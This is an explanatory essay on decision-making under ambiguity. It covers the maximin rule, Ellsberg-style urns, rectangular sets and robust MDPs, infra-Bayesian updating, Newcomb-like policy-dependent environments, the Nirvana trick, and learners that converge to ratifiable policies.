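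The maximin rule says to choose the plan whose lowest expected payoff is highest. If 𝓜 is the set of environments μ that the agent considers possible, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

min E(payoff | π, μ), where the minimum is over all μ in 𝓜

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, attribute this rule to a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. It is less cautious than planning for the worst outcome. If getting inside is worth 1 and each try at the keypad subtracts 0.01, planning for the worst outcome rules out even one try. But if the agent knows that each try works with probability at least 1/4, trying once, and again if that fails, guarantees an expected payoff of at least 7/16 − 0.0175 = 0.42, so an agent that follows the maximin rule tries.

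### An urn that reverses a preference

The rule is straightforward when the agent makes one choice at the start, but it becomes problematic when the agent learns something partway through a run.

Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, a version of an example by Daniel Ellsberg. Somebody draws one ball at random. Let x be the probability that it is black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. A person can place one of two bets:

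| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black-or-yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red-or-yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − x | 1/3 |

Before the draw, the maximin rule favours black-or-yellow.

Now suppose the person doesn't have to choose until they hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay 1; otherwise, the person chooses between black and red. The best plan should still be to bet on black, since it has the same payoffs as the black-or-yellow bet. But suppose the person hears "not yellow" and updates each possible distribution separately by Bayes' rule. The probability of black becomes x/(1/3 + x), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Black now guarantees 0 and red guarantees 1/3, so the person abandons the plan and bets on red.

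Before the draw, a shortage of black balls did not hurt the black-or-yellow bet, because the urn then held more yellow balls, which paid the same. Once yellow is ruled out, a shortage of black balls lowers the chance of winning, so the preference reverses.

The agent's preference still changes after the news when the urn must contain some black and some yellow balls. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) uses the same kind of urn with x, the proportion of black balls, between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the draw, the guarantees are 2/3 for black-or-yellow and 1/2 for red-or-yellow, but after "not yellow" they are 1/3 for black and 2/5 for red. The preference also changes if the agent can choose between black and red by tossing a fair coin. In the original urn, the toss guarantees 1/2 after the news, which is better than either colour alone. Before the draw, however, planning to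 toss the coin also guarantees only 1/2, less than the 2/3 from planning to bet on black.

A sophisticated agent would foresee the change of mind, so it would value the situation at 1/3 if it could only choose between the colours. It would give up almost 1/3 to commit itself in advance or to avoid hearing about the ball. An agent that assigns a single probability to each colour never has this problem; Hanany and Klibanoff say that consistency over time comes "for free" under expected utility. If such an agent thinks x is above 1/3, black is the better bet both before and after the news.

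Hanany and Klibanoff also use the urn to show that backward recursion, or working backwards from the end, can miss the best plan. Suppose that both bets pay 0 on yellow instead of 1. Before the draw, black then guarantees 0 and red guarantees 1/3, so the best plan is to bet on red. After "not yellow", the person has the same information, options and payoffs as in the first version. Backward recursion therefore leads to the same colour in both versions, although the best plans differ.

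An agent that follows the maximin rule must therefore either change its original ranking of the plans or give up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

### Letting every step vary independently

Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism. They require the set of distributions to be rectangular, which means that the possibilities at each step can combine freely with the possibilities at every other step. In the notation above, 𝓜 must contain every environment that results from picking one distribution from M(r) for each run r, independently of the others. Backward recursion then works again, with

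Q(r, α) = min Σ p(e) · V(r –α→ e)

where the sum is over next states e and the minimum is over the distributions p in M(r –α→). If M always has one member, this is the ordinary expected value. If M contains every distribution over the possible next states, it is the value of the worst one.

Epstein and Schneider consider an agent that follows the maximin rule after every history and ignores what can no longer happen. They prove that its preferences are consistent over time exactly when its set of distributions is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

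At the urn, the first step determines whether the ball is yellow, and the second determines whether it is black or red. The probability of "not yellow" is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black after "not yellow" is between 0 and 2/3. In the real urn, x determines both probabilities. The smallest rectangular set that includes all the possible urns lets them vary separately, so it also includes a case where "not yellow" has probability 1 and black has probability 0. Every ball would then be red, although the person knows that 60 of the 90 are not. The plan to bet on black earns 0 in this case, while the plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3 across the whole set. The person now prefers red both before and after the news, but has lost the original preference for black-or-yellow because of a case they know is impossible.

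Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency over time is problematic in this example. They distinguish the probability distributions that an agent thinks possible from the larger set that it uses to make choices, and the extra distributions in the larger set needn't be beliefs about the world. They also argue that in many economic applications, people's uncertainty is naturally about one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in every period, and the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in some interval around 1/2. The interval may depend on the whole history, so a rectangular set doesn't have to be Markov.

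Operations researchers developed the same idea for Markov environments, as robust Markov decision processes. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) were concerned that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate poorly. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of distributions to each combination of state and action. According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), both papers let the probabilities for each combination vary independently of the others, which makes it possible to compute the best policy efficiently with a worst-case version of the usual recursion.

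Without such a restriction, the calculation can be intractable. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that even evaluating a given policy against an arbitrary set is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also covers a weaker form of rectangularity that still allows efficient computation. It lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on one another, but not the probabilities for different states.

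A lock with two buttons shows how much an agent can lose by treating linked possibilities as independent. Suppose the lock allows two tries. On a type A lock, the red button works with probability 3/4 and the blue one with probability 1/4. On a type B lock, the probabilities are reversed. The agent doesn't know which type of lock it faces.

| What the agent assumes | Best plan | Guaranteed probability of getting in |
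|---|---|---|
| the lock has the same type on both tries | press one button, then the other | 13/16 |
| the type may change between tries | toss a fair coin before each try | 3/4 |
| each button's probability may vary separately | press any button twice | 7/16 |

In the first row, pressing both buttons fails with probability 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16 on either type. The second row corresponds to the weaker form of rectangularity if the model treats the two tries as different states. In the third row, both buttons may be poor at once, so the agent sees no advantage in switching. The first plan also requires memory, even though each possible lock is Markov, because the agent has to know which button it has already pressed.

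### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, keeps the original ranking and gives up consequentialism. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that the best plan under the maximin rule often hedges between possible outcomes. An agent that updates each distribution separately discards the branches that didn't happen, so it loses its reason to hedge. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of what those branches were worth.

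Each possible distribution becomes a pair (m, b), where m assigns weights to histories and b is a number. The weights needn't add up to 1. The value of a plan under this pair is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its weight in m, plus b. At the start, m is an ordinary probability distribution and b is 0. When the agent observes something, it does the following for every pair:

- it removes the weight of the histories that the observation rules out, and leaves the other weights as they are;
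- it adds to b the payoffs that its plan would have earned on those histories, multiplied by their weights.

The agent then chooses the plan whose lowest value over all the pairs is highest. A rescaling step makes a constant payoff of 0 worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 worth 1, but it never changes which plan is best.

After "not yellow", the remaining weights at the urn are 1/3 for red and x for black. The person would have earned 1 on yellow, so b is 2/3 − x. The values are

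black: x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which is at least 1/3

The person therefore compares the same guarantees as before the draw, 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, and bets on black as planned. If both bets paid 0 on yellow, b would be 0. Black would then guarantee 0 and red 1/3, so the person would bet on red, which was the best plan in that version.

Leaving the weights as they are also preserves evidence. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of only 0.01 keeps a total weight of 0.01, so the agent's later choices make little difference to the value calculated under that distribution. Updating each distribution separately would scale this weight back up to 1. If the set contains only one distribution, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian one.

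The drawback is that the agent has to remember how much it would have earned in situations that can no longer occur, which requires knowing what it would have done in them. Two people who have the same information about the urn and hear the same news may update differently because they had different payoffs on yellow. The value of a run no longer depends only on what follows it, so the simple recursion no longer works.

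Hanany and Klibanoff show that if an agent is to keep its original ranking, its updating must depend on the available options or on its earlier choices. They propose applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the choice the agent faces. At the urn where yellow pays 1, the person could keep only the distributions with x of at least 1/3. Black would then guarantee 1/2 and red 1/3, so the person would still bet on black.

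An agent can have reason to care what a yellow ball would have paid even after learning that the ball isn't yellow, though this may seem irrational. If it ignores that payoff, it will predictably abandon plans that it has good reason to make. There can also be reasons to reject consequentialism outside urn problems. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) points out that policy makers, for example in health care, may care about how they reach a decision as well as its outcome.

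Kosoy notes that an agent can avoid updating by choosing its whole policy in advance and following it. This approach, resolute choice, gives the same result in the urn example as the infra-Bayesian update, which lets the agent make each decision as it arises.

### Experiments with worst-case agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) tested a first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and each arm gives a random reward. As a check, the experimenters gave the agent a single distribution, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

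In the first comparison, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, could change the probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 instead of 0.3. At worst, it would earn an average of 0.3 less per step than the first arm paid, if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4. Always choosing the first arm could earn an average of 0.5 less per step than the second arm paid, if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8.

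The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some of them chose the first arm. The experimenters acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would have chosen the second arm too. The experiment shows that a bad prior can make a Bayesian agent perform poorly, but not that a Bayesian agent has to have a bad prior.

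In the second comparison, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. Risky worlds also contained a trap that safe worlds lacked, a small chance of a loss of 1,000 from the arm that gave rewards more often. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse of the two kinds of world, but it used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often. The table gives results for agents that always chose the arm that looked best at the time.

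| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling made little difference to the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2 in the mostly risky worlds.

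These figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent chose the trapped arm. Each such choice then adds 9.6 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically made only one such choice. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior seems to have kept choosing the trapped arm until a catastrophe occurred, which would happen in about 63% of runs. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up 0.4 at nearly every step by avoiding a usually harmless arm.

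The Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.01 appears in both settings, so we can use it to estimate when caution helps. Treating the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent gains 600 relative to this agent in a risky world and loses about 39 in a safe one, so it does better on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. But a Bayesian agent doesn't need an accurate prior to be cautious. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm, where q is its probability that the world is risky, and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. The experiment tested one prior below this threshold and one far above it, and the infra-Bayesian agent did better only than the agent with the lower prior.

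All of these problems are stateless, which means that the agent's choices don't change the situation it faces next. The experiments therefore say nothing about planning over long histories, which the experimenters leave for future work. Their guarantees also still allow regret to grow in proportion to time. (The next section covers their experiment on Newcomb's problem.)

### Bayesian objections to the maximin rule

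A Bayesian can object that choosing a set of distributions is as arbitrary as choosing a prior. In the first bandit comparison, lowering the second arm's minimum from 0.4 to 0.29 would make the agent choose the first arm forever, even though the middle of the second arm's range would still be higher. The best reply is that people sometimes know only the limits, as with the urn, whose label gives the number of red balls but no probabilities for the number of black ones. The objection still holds when the limits are also guesses, as they might be for a person who estimates the reliability of a lock.

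Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy's reply is about environments too complex for the agent to model. Suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and its hypothesis is that every second digit is 0. The set of all distributions with this property does not constrain the other digits. An average over the set makes definite predictions about them, and the agent can only use an average it can compute. The agent is then certain that the whole sequence follows some rule simple enough for it to compute, which may be false. This is a good reason to use sets when the environment contains other agents as complex as the agent itself, but a weak one in the urn example, where averaging is easy.

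The most common complaint about the maximin rule is that it is too pessimistic. One far-fetched possibility, such as the fault that sets off the keypad's alarm whatever anyone does, can leave the rule unable to choose between plans. Infra-Bayesian agents reduce this problem by assigning probabilities to sets of distributions. On AXRP, Kosoy describes the value of a plan as an average over hypotheses, where each hypothesis is one of these sets and contributes its own worst case. If the fault is a separate hypothesis with probability w, and an alarm is worth −3, it lowers the value of every plan by 3w and leaves their order unchanged, so the other hypotheses determine the choice. This partly concedes the Bayesian position, because the agent still needs a prior, though only over hypotheses that may leave much of the world undescribed.

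The same device can allow a worst-case agent to learn. In the first bandit comparison, the agent would stay with the second arm even if the first had paid more for a million steps, because the mechanism could change the probabilities at the next step. If the probabilities were fixed from the start, that record would be good evidence and staying would be a mistake. An agent can give some weight to both hypotheses and try the first arm occasionally. Kosoy says that if the real world belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. Traps can prevent this, as they can for other learners.

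## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Suppose a guard can find out what anyone approaching the keypad door plans to do, and switches off the lock for people who would make a third try after two failures, so that no try opens the door. A third try still sets off the alarm. Two people arrive, and both press the keys at the first decision. The one who would stop after two failures may get in, but the one who would keep trying can't. Both of their runs so far are outside –try→. A state transformer function τ has only one value for each run, so no such function can represent both cases.

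The guard responds to what a person would do, including after two failures that may never happen. In a policy-dependent environment like this one, the probability of the next observation and reward has the form

μ(xₖ | z₍<k₎ yₖ, π)

where π is the agent's policy. In an ordinary history-dependent environment, π makes no difference once the history and the current action are given.

Detecting policy dependence requires comparing policies, because for any fixed π the formula gives an ordinary μ. Someone who measured how often the lock opens for people who stop after two failures would expect a 3/4 probability that a person who keeps trying gets in. But with this guard, someone who keeps trying never gets in and always sets off the alarm, for a payoff of −3.

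Formally, a modeller can remove policy dependence by making the choice of a policy the agent's first action, so that the guard responds to a past action. The keypad with three decisions has seven unfinished runs and two actions, so the first action would have 2⁷ = 128 options. Like using the whole history as the state, this redescription always works but can be very large. It also assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and much of the dispute about the best-known policy-dependent environment is about whether that assumption holds.

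### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

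Let the opaque box contain 10 or 0 and the transparent box 1, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not which action the agent will end up taking, so it fills the box with probability p. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study this version with slightly different payoffs. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 1. The expected reward of the policy as a whole is

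p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

Two-boxing is the better action under every policy, but the best policy is to always one-box.

Prediction alone doesn't make an environment policy-dependent. In most versions of the problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. As Bell and colleagues note, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions because the probability of each reward depends only on the action.

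Repeated play with someone who only observes past actions also differs from play with a policy reader. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box in the first round, and in each later round fills it if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. A policy reader instead fills the box in exactly the rounds where the agent's policy will one-box.

| Policy over ten rounds | Total with the observer | Total with the policy reader |
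|---|---|---|
| always one-box | 100 | 100 |
| one-box nine times, then two-box | 101 | 91 |
| always two-box | 20 | 10 |

With the observer, one-boxing benefits the agent only by filling the next box, so it has no benefit in the last round. This environment is history-dependent with a memory of one action, like a tit-for-tat opponent. With the policy reader, two-boxing lowers the agent's reward by 9 in every round, including the last. In a single round, a two-boxing agent gets 11 with the observer and 1 with the policy reader.

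Bell and colleagues give a more practical example. Suppose a self-driving car tests a careful and an aggressive style by picking one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested. In a model of one car alone, the environment depends on that car's policy. If the model's runs included every car's actions, history dependence would be enough, because the drivers are reacting to the past behaviour of other cars of the same type.

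### The causal argument for two-boxing

Under causal decision theory, an agent should take the action with the best effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent should two-box. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action that it would be best to learn it had taken. One-boxing is good evidence that the opaque box is full, so the agent should one-box.

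A causal decision theorist can accept that an agent should commit to one-boxing before the prediction, because the commitment would affect the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) that whether it does depends on the predictor's method. If the predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth, a commitment made later in life cannot affect the prediction, and causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing. The argument for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed and varies only the action, much as ordinary regret holds an opponent's recorded responses fixed.

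Several philosophers and computer scientists have suggested that causal decision theory might recommend one-boxing after all. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent that sees two boxes can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 expects one-boxing to be better by

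1/2 · $1,000,000 − 1/2 · $1,000 = $499,500

Any probability above 1/1,001 of being the simulation is enough to favour one-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. One view keeps heads and tails equally likely and divides tails between the real agent and the simulation, which gives 1/4. Another gives equal weight to the agent's three possible situations, which gives 1/3. The agent should one-box on either view, but only the second accounts for the full $499,000 difference between the two policies. With a probability of 1/3, one-boxing is better by about $332,667 per choice, and the agent makes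 1.5 choices on average, counting those in the simulation, which gives a total of $499,000.

This approach replaces policy dependence with ordinary causation by copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues examine when that is possible. A finite number of simulations can exactly reproduce only certain polynomials in the agent's probabilities. For example, if the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³. Simulations can approximate any continuous dependence on the policy. If the dependence has jumps, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents that are certain to one-box, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about being a copy make causal decision theory agree with the best policy.

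A predictor might also work without simulating anything, for example by relying on DNA. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps regard anything certain to act exactly like it as a copy of itself. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because such a predictor need not contain anything that faces two boxes and deliberates about what to do.

### Learners that value actions

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Let q_π(a) be the expected reward of action a when the environment responds to policy π. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that policy:

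π(a) > 0 only if q_π(a) is the highest value of any action

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it becomes greedy in the long run and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it converges to. If the policy were not ratifiable, the learner's estimates would eventually favor a better action, and it would move away from the policy.

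In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that nearly always one-boxes and occasionally explores gets about 10 from one-boxing and 11 from two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes more often, and the predictor leaves the box empty more often. If the learner converges, its expected reward falls to 1 per round, the lowest of any policy. A learner that stops exploring early enough could stay with one-boxing, because it would never observe the higher reward from two-boxing.

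Ratifiable policies can also be good. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the traveller will be. He knows the traveller's probabilities but not the final choice. In a version used by Bell and colleagues, escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability q, the expected rewards are

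Aleppo: 5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q

Damascus: 10q + 0(1 − q) = 10q

A traveller who always picks one city would do better in the other, so a ratifiable policy must make the two cities equal in value. This happens at q = 2/3, where each city is worth about 6.7. The traveller's overall expected reward, 20q − 15q², is also highest at q = 2/3, so the ratifiable policy is the best one here.

Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if its response changes continuously with the policy, but learners may fail to reach it. In the original version of Death in Damascus, where both deaths are worth 0, the ratifiable policy visits each city with probability 1/2 and earns 5. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability ε of exploring, so it can never choose each city with probability 1/2 on a given day. Even if it ends up spending half its days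 in each city, Death can predict its location each day with near certainty, so the learner earns close to 0 rather than 5.

A softmax learner can mix actions because it gives a higher probability to actions it estimates to be better, without ruling out the others. In simulations of the version with q = 2/3, softmax learners reliably found the right mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct an environment with three actions where they prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy there is to mix all three actions equally, and a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it.

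Failing to converge isn't always bad. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move with probability 1/3, which earns −3 on average. This is the worst possible policy, whereas an agent that always plays rock always draws. In simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves and stayed with each one for longer and longer. At any given time, such a learner and its opponent both play mostly the same move, so they mostly draw. With ε = 0.01, as in those simulations, the learner's average reward is about −0.09.

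These failures come from assigning values to actions. As Bell and colleagues report, learners that assign values to whole policies end up with the best policy they consider, even when the environment is policy-dependent. The difficulty is the number of policies, which is already 128 in the keypad example.

### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesian agents can represent many policy-dependent environments as sets of ordinary ones. This method, called the Nirvana trick, treats the prediction of the agent's policy as an unknown choice the environment makes at the start, and it relies on the maximin rule. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, explains the trick with Newcomb's problem.

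For each deterministic policy ρ, the modeller defines an environment that responds as the original policy-dependent environment would to an agent with policy ρ, as long as the agent's actions match ρ. If the agent deviates from ρ, it receives an unlimited reward, called Nirvana. Each environment's response depends only on the history and the current action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and evaluates each of its policies by the worst case.

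| Agent's policy | The environment predicts one-boxing | The environment predicts two-boxing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | 10 | ∞ (instead of 0) | min(10, ∞) = 10 |
| two-box | ∞ (instead of 11) | 1 | min(∞, 1) = 1 |

A wrong prediction would give the agent an unlimited reward, so an environment that predicts wrongly is never the worst case. The agent therefore one-boxes. Without that reward, the lowest values would be 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, and the agent would two-box.

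The unlimited reward is only a device for calculation, and no agent ever receives it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces it with a dead end. When an action contradicts the prediction, no next state is possible, as when τ returns the empty set, and the missing probability adds nothing to the agent's loss. The worst case is the one with the highest loss, so it again includes wrong predictions only when they are unavoidable.

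In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader objects that the trick is just evidential decision theory in disguise, with probability 0 assigned to wrong predictions. The author agrees that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but replies that they differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 1/2 · (−$100) + 1/2 · $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying is a $100 loss under both causal and evidential reasoning. An infra-Bayesian agent still pays, because its update keeps the value of what would have happened on tails.

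Evidential reasoning can also make an agent pay when it shouldn't. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either there are termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average.

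| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Infra-Bayesian agent | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

### Predictions that no action can disprove

The Nirvana trick fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A policy has to specify what the agent does when it sees the large box full and when it sees it empty.

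| Policy | Actual reward | Lowest value with the Nirvana trick |
|---|---|---|
| one-box in both cases | 10 | 0 |
| one-box if full, two-box if empty | 10 | 1 |
| two-box if full, one-box if empty | 0 | 0 |
| two-box in both cases | 1 | 1 |

An agent with the second policy may face an environment that predicts two-boxing whether the box is full or empty. The box is empty, so the agent two-boxes, as predicted. The prediction about the full box is wrong, but the agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and receives 1 instead of Nirvana. The trick therefore can't distinguish the second policy from the fourth, although the second earns ten times as much.

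Infra-Bayesian theory distinguishes three kinds of belief about an environment:

- causal beliefs, where the response depends only on the history and the current action;
- pseudocausal beliefs, where it can also depend on the policy, but not on what the agent would do in situations that have probability 0;
- acausal beliefs, where it can depend on the policy in any way.

Suppose policy B would take the same action as policy A in every situation that can arise under A. A pseudocausal belief must then allow the same results under B as under A. In the transparent version, an agent with the fourth policy always sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets 1. The second policy would also take both boxes on seeing an empty box, so a pseudocausal belief must allow this result under the second policy too. A perfect predictor rules out that result under the second policy, which makes the problem acausal.

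The guard at the keypad can be of either kind. Suppose the guard switches off the lock because he wrongly expects someone to make a third try. That person fails twice and then waits, which contradicts the prediction, so the Nirvana trick can represent this guard. If the guard instead closes a gate before the person reaches the door, someone wrongly turned away has no chance to contradict the prediction. The worst case is then a closed gate for every policy, so the trick gives an agent no reason to plan to stop after two failures.

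The trick works again if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If it wrongly fills or empties the transparent box with probability 0.01, every situation can arise, so any wrong prediction might be exposed. Even a small chance of an unlimited reward has unlimited value, so no wrong prediction can be the worst case. One-boxing if the box is full and two-boxing if it is empty is then worth 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · 1 = 9.91, while always two-boxing is worth only 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 11 = 1.1.

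The version with dead ends also needs repetition, because a 1% chance of a dead end removes only 1% of the loss in a single round. If the environment makes the same wrong prediction for 500 rounds, with a 1% chance of exposure each time, it avoids a dead end with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a general theorem for problems that satisfy a form of pseudocausality. As the agent plays more rounds and gives later ones more weight, the best policies in the reconstruction also become best in the original problem.

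### An experiment with an imperfect predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested its agent on Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs of 10 and 1 and a predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a perfect predictor expects one-boxing with probability p, while a predictor with accuracy α = 0.5 guesses at random. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and chose the best value of p from a range.

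The agent two-boxed when α was below 0.55 and one-boxed when it was above. This threshold follows from the payoffs. An agent that always one-boxes finds the opaque box full with probability α, so its expected reward is 10α. An agent that always two-boxes finds it full with probability 1 − α, so its expected reward is 10(1 − α) + 1 = 11 − 10α. These are equal when 20α = 11, so α = 0.55. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the expected reward is linear in p. With the original $1,000 and $1,000,000, the same calculation gives 0.5005, so one-boxing can be the better policy even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

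The experiment confirms that the program calculates correctly, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. The agent had nothing to learn, and its beliefs included the predictor's response to each policy, so it didn't need the Nirvana trick. Any agent that had the same information and compared whole policies would switch at the same point.

### Agents that predict their own actions

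The agents described so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents whose hypotheses are about "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and what it learns about either can change what it expects of the other. For example, two AI systems built from the same base model are likely to act alike, so each system's choice is evidence about the other's.

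This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. With the earlier payoffs, an agent that assigns probability m to its copy making the same choice expects 3m from cooperating and 5(1 − m) + m = 5 − 4m from defecting. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Bell and colleagues' learners, however, can converge only to defection, because it is the only ratifiable policy against a player with the same policy. Each learner then earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

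Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason to expect such similarities. An agent whose prior favours simple universes also favours universes with similar agents, because one description can cover several agents. They prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. That condition requires each agent to be able to consider universes that contain agents as complex as itself, which they show is possible for idealized agents but not for ones a real computer could run.

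Agents of this kind reason evidentially, so they inherit the problems of evidential decision theory. One that received the letter about termites would presumably pay, since paying is evidence that the house has none. Such an agent also has to stay slightly uncertain about its own choices. If it is sure it will cooperate, it gives defecting a probability of 0, and the expected reward given an event of probability 0 is undefined, so it cannot compare the two choices.
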